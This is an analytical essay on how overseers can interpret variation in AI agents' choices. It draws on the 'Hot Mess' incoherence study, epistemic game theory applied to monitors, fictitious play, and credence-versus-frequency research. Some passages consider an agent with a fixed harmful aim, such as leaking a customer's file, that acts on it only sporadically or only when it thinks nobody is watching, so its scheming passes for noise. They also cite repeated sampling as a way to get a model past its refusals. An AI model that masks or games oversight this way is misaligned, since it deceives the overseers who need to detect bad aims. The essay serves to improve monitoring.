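The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models, all from 2025, with at least 30 answers to most questions. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, coding, and questions about risky behavior such as resisting shutdown. In every setting, errors were more inconsistent on questions where models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also split the answers to each question by length. Errors were more inconsistent in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same. This doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency, because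 some questions may have more wrong answers that a long argument can make plausible.

The effect of model size varied. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their errors were as inconsistent as smaller models' errors, or slightly more inconsistent. In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as model size increased.

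Averaging $E$ answers reduced the inconsistency, with variance falling in proportion to $1/E$ and bias staying the same, as the theory predicts. Agents often can't use this method, because many actions can't be undone and tried again.

Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM objects in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that their measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A model with tiny variance and even tinier bias would count as almost completely incoherent, even though it hardly ever fails. He also argues that in most of the experiments, larger models' errors were at least as consistent as those of smaller models, and that small models' bias reflects a lack of ability rather than a wrong goal.

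In a reply, Hägele and colleagues agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. In their revised summary, they call the link with reasoning length their most robust finding and the link with model intelligence inconsistent. They also acknowledge that their method needs a well-defined right answer, which limits what it can measure about hidden goals.

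### A fixed aim pursued unreliably

An agent can pursue a fixed harmful aim unreliably, so an overseer can't conclude that an agent has no such aim just because its bad behavior varies from run to run. Suppose an agent sends a customer's file to an outside address in 5 percent of its runs. It may have mixed up two addresses in those runs, or it may want to send the file out every time but notice a way to do so in only one run out of twenty. If the overseer scores each run by whether the file stayed private, the pass rate is 95 percent in both cases, and variance also makes up 95 percent of the error in both.

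Scheming would show up as bias if the agent reached its own goal in every run, but mostly as variance if it usually failed. It would also show up mostly as variance if the agent schemed only when some hidden detail suggested that nobody was watching, and the overseer pooled runs with and without that detail.

The logit formula separates an agent's aims, which determine its payoffs, from its reliability, which determines its precision. Suppose an agent's aims make a harmful action worth 1 more to it than the safe one. It chooses the harmful action 73 percent of the time at precision 1 and 95 percent at precision 3. If its aims instead make the harmful action worth 1 less, those figures fall to 27 and 5 percent. Making an agent more reliable therefore reduces harm from noise but increases harm from bad aims.

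Noise can be dangerous even when the model has no harmful aim, especially if someone who does have one can choose among the results. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that models often switch between refusing and complying when they get the same harmful request again. If a model complies 5 percent of the time, independently on each try, a user who asks 20 times has a 64 percent chance of getting it to comply at least once.

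To look for a fixed aim, an overseer should compare the failures as well as count them. If an agent mixes up addresses, the files should go to various places, often ones with names similar to the correct address. If they always go to the same unrelated address, ordinary noise is a poor explanation. The overseer can also run a test where the way to send the file out is easy to notice but the task gives no reason to use it. A careless agent should send the file out about as often as before, while an agent that aims to send it out should do so more often, unless it recognizes the test.

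## Randomness as the observer's belief: Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions

A mixed strategy can also describe somebody else's uncertainty about the agent. On this reading, Row plays Top without randomizing, and the one-half in Row's equilibrium strategy is the probability that Column, who can't see Row's choice, assigns to Top.

Harsanyi's players take definite actions that look random from outside only because he gave each player private payoffs. Aumann dropped the private payoffs in 1987, because players don't know what others will do even without them. In matching pennies, for example, each player knows which side of the coin they will show, thinks the other is equally likely to show either side, and knows that the other thinks the same about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the modern version of this view into three claims: players do not randomize, the probabilities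 in a mixed strategy represent uncertainty about what a player will do, and this uncertainty belongs to the other players.

The indifference problem then disappears, because Row isn't choosing odds and so needs no reason to prefer one set over another. But we now need to explain why Column should assign a probability of exactly one half to each of Row's actions.

### Two players

A player's conjecture is the probabilities they assign to what the others will do. A player is rational if their action maximizes their expected payoff given their conjecture, and knows something if they assign it probability 1. Players have mutual knowledge of a fact if each knows it. They have common knowledge of it if each also knows that they all know it, each knows that, and so on without end. Two employees who privately read the same memo have mutual knowledge of what it says. If their manager instead reads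 it aloud to them together, they have common knowledge of it.

In 1987, Aumann thought that mixed equilibria looked "quite special and rather unnatural" on this reading, because players would have to act as if their beliefs about each other were common knowledge. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, showed that two players need less than common knowledge. Their Theorem A states that if each player knows both players' payoffs, that both are rational, and what both players' conjectures are, then the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

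To prove this, suppose Column's conjecture gives a positive probability to some action of Row's, such as Top. Column is certain of Row's payoffs, conjecture and rationality. If Top were not a best response to Row's conjecture, Column would be certain that Row won't play it, and could not give it a positive probability. So every action Column thinks Row might play is a best response to Row's conjecture. The same argument works with the players reversed, so the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

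In Foster's game with $k = 4$, suppose that Column assigns probability 1/2 to Top and Row assigns probability 1/4 to Left. Row then expects a payoff of 1.75 from either Top or Bottom, and Column expects 1.5 from either Left or Right, so both players are rational whatever they do. Row may already have decided on Top and be certain to play it, and Column may have settled on Right. All the conditions of the theorem can still hold, as long as Column doesn't know what Row has decided.

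Other conjectures lead to contradictions. Suppose Column expects Top with probability 0.6. Then Right is worth 1.6 to Column, and Left is worth 1.4. If Row knows Column's conjecture, Row is certain that Column will play Right, so Row plays Bottom. But if Column knows that Row expects Right, Column can't expect Top at all. Column can hold the 0.6 conjecture only if one player is wrong or unsure about the other.

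The theorem does not imply that the players' actions form an equilibrium. In the example, Row plays Top against Right and gets 1, but would have got 2 by playing Bottom. Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, therefore treat Nash equilibrium as a property of players' beliefs, not of their play. For players who know this much about each other, the theorem rules out Column expecting Top with any probability other than one half, but it doesn't explain how Column came to that belief.

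### Several monitors watching one agent

With three or more players, the others may have different expectations of the agent. Suppose two monitors watch an agent that plays Row, and each must decide whether to inspect it. One has read a summary of the agent's reasoning and expects Top with probability 0.9, while the other has seen only past results and expects Top with probability 0.5, so no single mixture describes the agent.

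With more than two players, Aumann and Brandenburger's Theorem B adds two conditions. The players must have common knowledge of their conjectures, where mutual knowledge was enough for two players, and they must share a common prior. A common prior means that the players can be modeled as starting with the same probabilities and then receiving different information, so every disagreement comes from what they have learned. If they also have mutual knowledge of the payoffs and of each other's rationality, all the other players have the same conjecture about any given player, and these shared conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

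To see how a common prior produces agreement, suppose both monitors initially believe that half of all reasoning summaries favor Top, and that the agent plays Top 90 percent of the time after such a summary and 10 percent after any other. When the first monitor announces a forecast of 0.9, the second can infer which kind of summary it read and also moves to 0.9. But if the second monitor has always thought such summaries are worthless as evidence, the announcement doesn't change its forecast. The two then lack a common prior and can keep disagreeing openly.

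Aumann defended the common prior by arguing that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. This argument is hard to apply to monitors built on two different language models, because nobody can list everything each model has learned.

Agreement about each player separately isn't enough for an equilibrium either. In one of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples, Rowena and Colin play matching pennies while Matt chooses between a safe payoff of 2 and a bet that pays 3 if their coins match and 0 if they don't. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, the two coins are independent, so the bet is worth 1.5 and Matt takes the safe payoff. Aumann and Brandenburger instead suppose that everyone gives each coin an even chance of heads, but Matt thinks the coins will match with probability 3/4. The bet is then worth 2.25 to him, so he takes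 it. All three players are rational, have a common prior and know one another's conjectures. The equilibrium fails because the conjectures are not common knowledge. Aumann and Brandenburger add that similar examples exist for any finite number of levels of "everyone knows that everyone knows".

An overseer of two copies of one model is in Matt's position. Aumann describes a person who knows that two others went to the same business school but doesn't know what it teaches, and so may expect them to act alike without being able to guess how. Copies of a model have even more in common. If each copy approves a fraudulent payment 5 percent of the time, both will approve it 0.25 percent of the time if their errors are independent, and 5 percent of the time if they always err together. An overseer who knows only each copy's separate error rate can't tell which of these cases applies.

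Later papers weakened these conditions. Barelli (2009), in *Consistency of beliefs and epistemic conditions for Nash and correlated equilibria*, replaced the common prior with a weaker requirement, which amounts to there being no bet on verifiable events that all the players would accept. Two monitors could settle a bet on the agent's next action by reading the log, but not a bet on what a third monitor privately expects. Bach and Tsakas (2014), in *Pairwise epistemic conditions for Nash equilibrium*, went further and imposed conditions on only some pairs of players. *Pairwise interactive knowledge and Nash equilibrium* likewise requires common knowledge of conjectures only within pairs, so monitors could compare their forecasts two at a time.

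Polak (1997) found in *Epistemic conditions for Bayesian Nash equilibrium, and common knowledge of rationality* that if the payoffs are common knowledge, Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions imply that the players' rationality is common knowledge too. Bach and Tsakas's conditions, by contrast, don't even require the players to believe in one another's rationality.

### Whether an overseer and an agent meet the conditions

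The overseer must know the agent's payoffs, but usually knows only its instructions. Foster's prompts listed both players' earnings without telling the models to maximize them. A mistake about payoffs can lead to a wrong prediction even if the other conditions hold. Suppose Column thinks that $k$ is 2 when it is 4, and each player expects the other to choose either option half the time. Column believes that the game is in equilibrium and both players are indifferent. But Row expects 2.5 from Top and 1.5 from Bottom, so Row is certain to play Top.

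The agent must also be rational, meaning it must maximize something. Foster's evidence on this depends on whether the models reasoned before replying. With reasoning, all six models chose Top in 95 to 99.7 percent of their replies as Row when $k$ was 8. Goeree and Holt's human players did so 96 percent of the time. Top is the best response for anyone who expects Left more than one time in eight, so these models may well have been rational in Aumann and Brandenburger's sense. If so, they were wrong about Column, because a rational Column who expected them to choose Top this often would always play Right.

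The open-weight models' immediate answers are harder to reconcile with maximizing. Foster compared the twelve versions of each prompt, which differ only in the letters and order of the actions, at the two higher values of $k$. In 35 of 36 comparisons, the chance of choosing an action varied across versions by more than sampling could explain. The letters or order can affect a payoff-maximizing agent's choice only when its options are exactly tied.

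Knowledge of conjectures is the most demanding condition. Aumann and Brandenburger suggest it could hold for a car buyer who knows the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain, and so knows what he expects of her. An agent could be in the buyer's position if it has read its overseer's published estimate of how often such agents will break a rule.

The overseer also needs to know what the agent expects, such as how likely it thinks somebody is to check its work. The agent's reasoning may mention this, but seldom as a probability, and the overseer may see only a summary of that reasoning. In Foster's game, the models had almost no basis for predicting their opponent, because the prompt described it only as "another participant" and the choice as a one-time decision.

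This reading also fails when an overseer knows too much about an agent. Dekel and Siniscalchi discuss a "book of play", a rule everyone accepts that turns a player's complete beliefs into one definite action. If Column has the book and knows everything Row believes, Column knows whether Row will play Top and can't give it probability one half. The even odds in matching pennies must then come from actual randomizing or some further source of uncertainty, rather than from beliefs about a definite choice.

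A monitor that has a copy of the model and the agent's full prompt has something close to this book. If the software always picks the top-scoring token and does its arithmetic in a fixed order, the monitor can run the copy and see the action in advance. If the agent samples, the copy gives the monitor probabilities, but these describe a real random draw. The belief reading therefore fits a monitor with little access to the agent better than one that can rerun it.

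Even for human players, Dekel and Siniscalchi doubt that conditions like these can justify equilibrium. They regard the results for three or more players as negative because the results show how much one has to assume. They conclude that equilibrium "cannot arise out of strategic reasoning alone". *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* expresses a similar dissatisfaction, partly because of the common prior. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, other critics ask how players who choose at the same time could form correct beliefs about one another's choices. Dekel and Siniscalchi think learning may justify equilibrium better.

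### One choice and thousands of runs

The theorems concern a single play of a game, while an overseer may have a log of thousands of runs. A conjecture about what the agent will do in one run implies nothing about how often it will act that way over many runs.

Suppose a monitor knows that an agent always makes the same choice but doesn't know which. Before the first run, the monitor gives Top a probability of one half. A second monitor, who knows that its agent tosses a fair coin each time, also gives Top a probability of one half. After one run, the first monitor's conjecture becomes 0 or 1, while the second monitor's stays at one half. Over 1,000 runs, the first agent will play Top either 0 or 1,000 times, and the second will usually play it between 470 and 530 times.

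This matters more when the action is harmful. Suppose a monitor reports a 1 percent chance that a new agent will leak a file on its next run. That figure fits two situations, each with an expected 100 leaks over 10,000 runs. If each run carries an independent 1 percent risk, the total will almost certainly be between 70 and 130. If there is a 1 percent chance that the agent always leaks the file and a 99 percent chance that it never does, the total will be either 10,000 or 0. The overseer should ask which situation the report describes, because a short trial would almost certainly reveal an agent that always leaks but could easily miss one that leaks in 1 percent of runs.

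Most monitors are somewhere in between. They think that the agent has some fixed rate of playing Top, but don't know what it is. If a monitor starts by treating every rate as equally likely, then after $t$ plays of Top in $n$ runs, its probability of Top on the next run should be

$$\frac{t+1}{n+2}.$$

The conjectured probability of Top is one half before any runs, and 70 percent after 700 plays of Top in 1,000 runs. By then the starting belief hardly matters, and the conjecture nearly equals the frequency.

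The monitor's probability for an action on the next run matches the agent's rate of choosing it across runs only if two conditions hold. The rate must stay the same from run to run, whatever happened before, and the monitor must have no information that sets the next run apart from the others. A model update can change the rate. Gemma 4 split evenly between Top and Bottom, but the second condition fails for any monitor who knows which action the prompt listed first.

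### When the record becomes the belief

The calculation above also assumes that the agent doesn't react to the monitor. In a game, each player's behavior depends on what they expect of the other, so the rates shift as both of them learn. Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, is the simplest model of this. In every round, each player treats the proportions of the other's past choices as the probabilities of the other's next choice, and plays a pure best response to that belief.

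In Foster's game with $k = 4$, Row plays Top if Column has so far played Left more than a quarter of the time, and Bottom if less. Column plays Right if Row has played Top more than half the time, and Left if less. Suppose they start with Top and Left, and repeat their last choice whenever they are indifferent. The record of play then develops as follows.

| Rounds played | Share of Top | Share of Left |
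|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 27.0% |
| 1,000 | 52.0% | 26.7% |
| 10,000 | 51.4% | 24.9% |
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 25% |

Neither player randomizes or thinks about what the other knows, yet their conjectures approach the equilibrium. This is one way Column can come to expect Top with a probability of about one half.

But the choices look nothing like coin tosses. Row plays Top in every round from 674 to 797 and Bottom in every round from 798 to 926. A monitor who always predicted that Row would repeat its last choice would be wrong only 14 times in the first 1,000 rounds. Column's conjecture is a good summary of Row's past choices but a poor forecast of the next one. *Strong Convergence to Mixed Equilibria in Fictitious Play* (2015) describes a common pattern in which beliefs converge to an equilibrium while the choices keep cycling. Before an overseer uses a frequency as a forecast, it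 should check the order of the choices as well as their totals.

Separate records of two players' choices can also hide the correlation between them. Suppose two agents each earn 1 if they pick the same one of two tools and 0 if they don't, and they start with different tools. Each then switches to the tool the other has just used, so they miss each other again. If they also break ties this way, the pattern continues forever. Both records approach an even split, so each agent expects to match the other about half the time, but they never match. Monderer, Samet and Sela show more generally that beliefs can converge in fictitious play without players receiving the payoffs those beliefs lead them to expect.

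Games with two options per player are also a favorable case, because with three options the record itself can cycle forever. *On the convergence of fictitious play* (1998) concludes that, in general, play that repeats the same cycle of choices can't converge to a mixed equilibrium in which both players use more than two options. An agent that chooses among dozens of commands may never produce a stable frequency in this way.

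Finally, fictitious play requires both sides to see the record of past play. An overseer has the log, but an agent that starts every run in a fresh conversation does not, so it has to form its expectations from its training and its prompt. The overseer's conjecture can then settle on the actual frequency of the agent's choices without the two reaching an equilibrium. If Column watched one of Foster's reasoning models play Row at $k = 8$, Column would soon expect Top at least 95 percent of the time and would play Right in every round. The model would keep choosing Top and collecting the lowest prize unless somebody put the record into its prompt or trained it on the results.

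## Randomness as the agent's own uncertainty

Suppose an agent investigates the same server crash in 100 separate runs, and blames the database in 70 and the network in 30. A monitor who has read the logs may assign a probability of 0.7 to the agent blaming the database next time, but that number is the monitor's belief about the agent. The agent's own credence, its degree of belief that the database caused the crash, might also be 0.7, but it could just as well be 0.54 or 0.84, depending on how the agent turns its beliefs into choices.

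Researchers often treat how frequently a model gives an answer as its credence in that answer. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses agreement among sampled responses as the "intrinsic confidence" of several models, including GPT-5. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, illustrate the idea with a question about who directed *Fight Club*. On this approach, a model that answers "David Fincher" in 95 of 100 trials has a credence of about 0.95 that he did.

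### Why frequencies might reflect credences

The way models learn gives some support to this idea. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text and pays a penalty of $-\ln p$ when it gave probability $p$ to the word that came next. Suppose 70 percent of texts continue a certain passage with "database" and 30 percent with "network". A model that gives "database" probability $p$ has an average penalty of

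$$-0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.7$. The penalty is 0.61 there, compared with 0.69 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.76 at $p = 0.9$. Pretraining therefore pushes the model's probabilities toward the frequencies in the text, and at temperature 1 its answers follow those probabilities. If the people who wrote the text knew their subject, 0.7 is also a sensible credence.

But the model matches what people write, which may be wrong. If 70 percent of web pages credit a famous quotation to the wrong person, the same penalty teaches the model to name the wrong person 70 percent of the time.

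A more practical argument is that a model's repeated answers contain information about its errors. One way to check this is to measure calibration. If a model is calibrated, then, for example, 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right. Suppose an agent answers each of 100 questions many times, and its confidence is the share of runs that give its most common answer. That share is 90 percent on half of the questions and 60 percent on the rest. If the agent is calibrated, its most common answer is right on 45 of the first 50 questions and 30 of the others. If it is right on only 30 and 25, the gaps are 30 and 10 percentage points, and their average, the expected calibration error, is 20 points.

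Counting repeated answers is harder when a model writes freely, because the same answer can take many forms. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar dealt with this in 2023 by grouping answers that mean the same thing and measuring how widely the groups are spread. Their measure, semantic entropy, is

$$H = -\sum_g f_g \log_2 f_g,$$

where $f_g$ is the share of answers in group $g$. Suppose ten answers to the film question are "David Fincher" four times, "Fincher" twice, "It was David Fincher" once, "Quentin Tarantino" twice and "Sofia Coppola" once. If every wording counts separately, the entropy is 2.12 bits. Grouping by meaning gives shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 1.16. If all ten answers named Fincher, it would be 0.

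Researchers then check whether wrong answers have higher entropy than right ones. They usually report the AUROC, which *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) defines as the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct answer. A useless measure scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports scores between 0.67 and 0.83 for Falcon-7B-Instruct, a 2023 model, on five sets of questions. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) reports a lower average, 0.61 over 18 combinations of model and test, which rises to 0.73 with the paper's own way of comparing answers.

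### Models that agree with themselves and are wrong

On hard questions, newer models often repeat wrong answers. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 265,000 answers by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models to graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics, 50 per case. In all twelve comparisons, the more often a model gave its most common answer, the more likely that answer was to be right, but the correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59.

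The largest model, GPT-4.1, gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time in 77 percent of the science cases, and in 48 percent of those cases the answer was wrong. GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent and slightly more accurate. In a small check of three Claude models, Claude Opus 4.7 was the most consistent, but it was wrong on 36 percent of the questions where at least eight of its ten answers agreed, compared with 20 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

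Some of this agreement had little to do with the content of the answers. When Ding changed the order of the four options, GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer kept the same content on only 35 percent of the questions. A model that picks option C in every run may be responding to the option's place in the list more than to what it says.

*Last Step Matters* (2026) tested uncertainty measures on agents in 15 model-benchmark combinations and found that the measures predicted failure poorly until the run was nearly over. In a long task, an agent may already have taken irreversible actions by then.

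### Later training and settings change the spread

Further training on human preferences or other rewards can shrink the spread of a model's answers without giving it any new evidence. Suppose "database" starts at 70 percent and its reward, divided by the strength of the penalty for change, is 2 higher than that of "network". The formula in the section on noise then gives "database" about 95 percent after training. The rise would be the same even if raters preferred "database" only because that answer was clearer.

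In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers from each of two versions of Qwen3-14B to each of a set of questions about common misconceptions. All ten answers fell into one group on 1 percent of the questions for the pretrained version and 28.5 percent for the version with further training. When this happens, semantic entropy is 0 whether the answer is right or wrong, so it can't detect errors. The share of questions affected depends on how developers train the model, and was only 0.5 percent for a version of Tulu-3. It also depends on how researchers group the answers. In a larger test, it was 40 percent when Liu compared word pairs and 79 percent with a numerical measure of meaning.

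Adjusting the temperature also changes the frequencies, although it teaches the model nothing. Keeling and Street suggest that the least arbitrary choice is the temperature used in training, typically 1, with no restriction on which words the software can draw. Even then, they find no established mechanism that would make the frequencies match the model's credences.

Some variation in a model's output doesn't reflect uncertainty about a fact. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) measures the semantic entropy of stories that begin "Once upon a time", where a higher value for location means more varied settings. If a model set 70 percent of these stories in a castle, that figure wouldn't measure its confidence in any claim. The same is true of how often an agent chooses a particular name for a test file.

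### When stated confidence disagrees with frequency

An overseer can also ask the agent how confident it is, but its stated confidence may differ from how often it gives the same answer, and studies disagree about which is more reliable. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested models from two families on 100 trivia questions. Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, while agreement with three additional answers scored 0.765 and 0.790. By contrast, *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that agreement among samples was the most informative measure, though it took about ten times as much computation. The number of samples may explain part of the difference, because three extra answers allow only four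 levels of agreement.

Stated confidence is also an imperfect guide to a model's uncertainty. When Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers again with equivalent prompts, the stated confidence changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models rated their confidence in each of four answers, only one of which could be right, so the ratings should have added up to 100 percent. They totaled between 198 and 315 percent when the answers appeared as the model's own, and between 135 and 243 percent when they appeared as the user's. Credences that obey the laws of probability could not produce such totals, so at least some of these ratings don't directly report such credences.

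### Why a credence of 0.7 should not produce a frequency of 0.7

A Bayesian agent with a credence of 0.7 that the database is at fault would blame it in every run, provided both possible mistakes were equally bad. It would be right with probability 0.7. If it instead blamed the database at random in 70 percent of runs, it would be right with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$.

People and animals often engage in probability matching, which means choosing each option as often as it is likely to be right. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) lists reports of similar behavior in ants, bees, fish, ducks and pigeons. It also cites a comparison in which Yale students nearly always matched probabilities, while rats almost always chose the better option. Language models may not match probabilities even when asked to. Foster found that models told to choose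 with given odds tend to pick the more likely option.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested how models' choices depend on an inferred credence. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments. For each case, they asked a model 16 questions, some about probabilities and some about decisions. They inferred a single number $z$, the model's credence, from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time.

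Their formula for a choice between two options includes both matching and maximizing as special cases. If the agent should choose A whenever $z$ is above one half, it becomes

$$P(A) = \frac{z^b}{z^b + (1-z)^b},$$

where $b$ measures how sharply the choice depends on the credence. At $b = 1$, the agent matches probabilities. With a credence of 0.7, it chooses A 70 percent of the time at $b = 1$, 93 percent at $b = 3$ and 99 percent at $b = 5$. Smolin and Wilder found that stronger models come closer to a sharp threshold. An agent with $b = 5$ that chooses A in 70 percent of its runs has a credence of only 0.54.

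Capable models can still vary if their credences differ between runs. In another experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models write five separate pieces of reasoning about each case, then asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half of the variation in the probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. If the crash investigator's credence that the database is to blame is 0.55 in 70 runs and 0.45 in the other 30, and it always blames the likelier cause, it will blame the database in 70 percent of its runs. But its average credence is 0.52, and it doesn't have a credence of 0.7 in any run.

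### Acting on a guess drawn from one's beliefs

An agent using posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, chooses each action with a probability equal to its credence that the action is best. It draws a guess about the world at random from its current beliefs, then does whatever would be best if the guess were true.

Suppose an agent knows that its usual repair works 60 percent of the time, but has never tried a new one and thinks every success rate for it is equally likely. The agent draws a success rate for the new repair at random and uses that repair if the rate is above 60 percent. It therefore tries the new repair with probability 0.4, which is also its credence that the new repair is better. Both numbers rise to 0.64 if the new repair works on the first try and fall to 0.16 if it doesn't.

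This behavior makes sense because the agent can use what it learns. On a single attempt, the new repair has an expected success rate of only 50 percent, so the agent gives up some immediate success for information. Icard compares this with ordering an unfamiliar dish at a restaurant, which may be worthwhile for a regular customer but usually isn't on the last visit. An agent using posterior sampling, however, would try the new repair just as often on its last job. The Bayesian argument also applies to whole sequences of choices, so some fixed plan for when to experiment would do at least as well. Posterior sampling is attractive mainly because it is much easier to carry out.

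An agent that has no record of its earlier runs and isn't trained on them learns nothing from such experiments, so trying the new repair 40 percent of the time only lowers its success rate.

### One random policy, two explanations

Eysenbach and Levine showed that the same random behavior can be the best response to an uncertain goal or to an adversary. They studied a form of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability $\pi(a)$ of each action $a$. In the entropy-regularized form, the agent also gets a bonus for spreading out its choices. For a single choice with rewards $r(a)$, it maximizes

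$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) - \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\pi(a).$$

The best policy follows the logit formula for noisy choice with a precision of 1. If the rewards are 2 and 1, for example, the agent takes the better option 73 percent of the time.

To see how an uncertain goal can justify such a policy, suppose a cookie is in one of two jars and the agent keeps looking until it finds it, with the same odds on every try. Its credence that the cookie is in the left jar is 0.7. If it looks there with probability $\pi$, the expected number of tries is

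$$\frac{0.7}{\pi} + \frac{0.3}{1-\pi}.$$

If the agent always looks left, it may never find the cookie. Looking left with a probability equal to its credence takes 2 tries on average, the same as tossing a fair coin. The best policy is to look left 60 percent of the time, which takes 1.92 tries on average. In general, the best probabilities are proportional to the square roots of the credences, so even here the frequency doesn't equal the credence. An agent that follows this rule and looks left 70 percent of the time has a credence of 0.84 that the cookie is on the left.

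This result holds only if the agent doesn't use its memory of failed attempts. An agent that remembers them looks left first, then right, and needs only 1.3 tries on average. Eysenbach and Levine also describe a physician who tries treatments until the patient recovers, but a physician with good records has less reason to choose the next treatment at random.

An agent that knows its goal can still have reason to randomize if it faces an adversary. Suppose it chooses between rewards of 2 and 1, and also gets a bonus that depends on an opponent who knows the agent's odds and forecasts its choice. The bonus is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the opponent gave the chosen action, so the agent gets more when its action is harder to forecast. An agent that always takes the better option gets no bonus, for a total of 2. If it takes that option 73 percent of the time, the opponent's best forecast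 is those same odds, and the agent's total is 2.31 whichever option it takes, which is more than any other policy guarantees.

The 73 percent policy is therefore also the best one for a forgetful searcher with a credence of 0.88 that the cookie is in the left jar. An overseer who sees only the frequencies can't tell the two situations apart. If somebody tells the searcher where the cookie is, it should stop randomizing, while the agent facing the forecaster already knows its goal and should continue.

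The theorem doesn't show that an agent trained in this way faces either problem. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that their proof for uncertain goals doesn't explain where suitable rewards would come from. Developers may add the entropy bonus just to make the agent explore or to make training easier. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) later proved that the resulting policy also earns high reward under all sufficiently similar reward functions, so it may protect the agent against an adversary that nobody had in mind.

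The table shows what a 70 percent frequency would imply about an agent's credence under each rule.

| How the agent chooses | Credence in A if it chooses A 70 percent of the time |
|---|---|
| Matches probabilities | 0.70 |
| Uses posterior sampling | 0.70 that A is the better option |
| Follows a fairly sharp threshold ($b = 5$) | 0.54 |
| Searches with the same odds on every try | 0.84 |
| Takes the likelier option, with credences that differ between runs | Above 0.5 in 70 percent of runs |
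| Randomizes against a forecaster | Frequency alone doesn't tell |

### Whether language models have credences at all

These calculations assume that the agent has a credence to infer. Philosophers disagree about whether it does, as part of a wider debate. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes that debate as being about whether language models have human-like capacities or do shallow pattern matching.

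Keeling and Street take credences, or degrees of belief, to be real mental states that help cause behavior. They consider it plausible that language models have them but find the evidence inconclusive. Researchers can train a separate program to predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true, which suggests that the model carries information about truth. But a model could carry that information without having beliefs, let alone degrees of belief.

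They also point out that a model assigns probabilities to words, while a credence concerns a claim about the world. A model can agree that Fincher directed the film by writing "Yes", "sure" or "absolutely", and it gives some probability to irrelevant words such as "triangle". Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose to solve this by asking "Is it the case that $p$?" and defining the credence as

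$$\text{credence in } p = \frac{\text{probability of all ways to agree}}{\text{probability of all ways to agree or disagree}}.$$

If agreement has a total probability of 0.56, disagreement 0.24 and everything else 0.20, the credence is $0.56/0.80 = 0.7$.

Keeling and Street reject a formula of this kind because it leaves out replies such as "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the claim. Hofweber and colleagues exclude these replies on purpose because they regard them as the model's comments on its own confidence. Such comments ought to match the model's credence, so they shouldn't help define it. That answers the objection, but equivalent questions can still produce different probabilities. If "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" gives 0.7 and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" gives 0.8, anyone using the definition needs a reason to prefer one wording.

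Hofweber and colleagues doubt that models with only ordinary pretraining have beliefs. They argue that a false belief is defective, whereas the internal states of such a model serve their purpose as long as they help predict text. Further training that rewards truthfulness can give those states a new purpose and so make them beliefs. This complicates inferring credences from frequencies. The argument that the two should match relies on pretraining, but on this view beliefs may appear only after further training, which often changes the frequencies.

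Smolin and Wilder discuss the interpretationist view that a system has beliefs if assuming that it acts rationally on them predicts its actions well enough. Their results support attributing beliefs in this sense to the most capable models, though they accept that a skeptic could agree with every prediction and still deny that the models believe anything. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes stricter criteria, under which a belief inside a model should be accurate, coherent with other beliefs, represented in a uniform way and actually used.

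Evidence is mixed on whether models' probability estimates are coherent. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that estimates from models' internal activity rarely obey the laws of probability exactly, but usually need only modest adjustments to do so. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger pretrained models revise their probabilities more consistently with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for learning from evidence, than smaller ones do.

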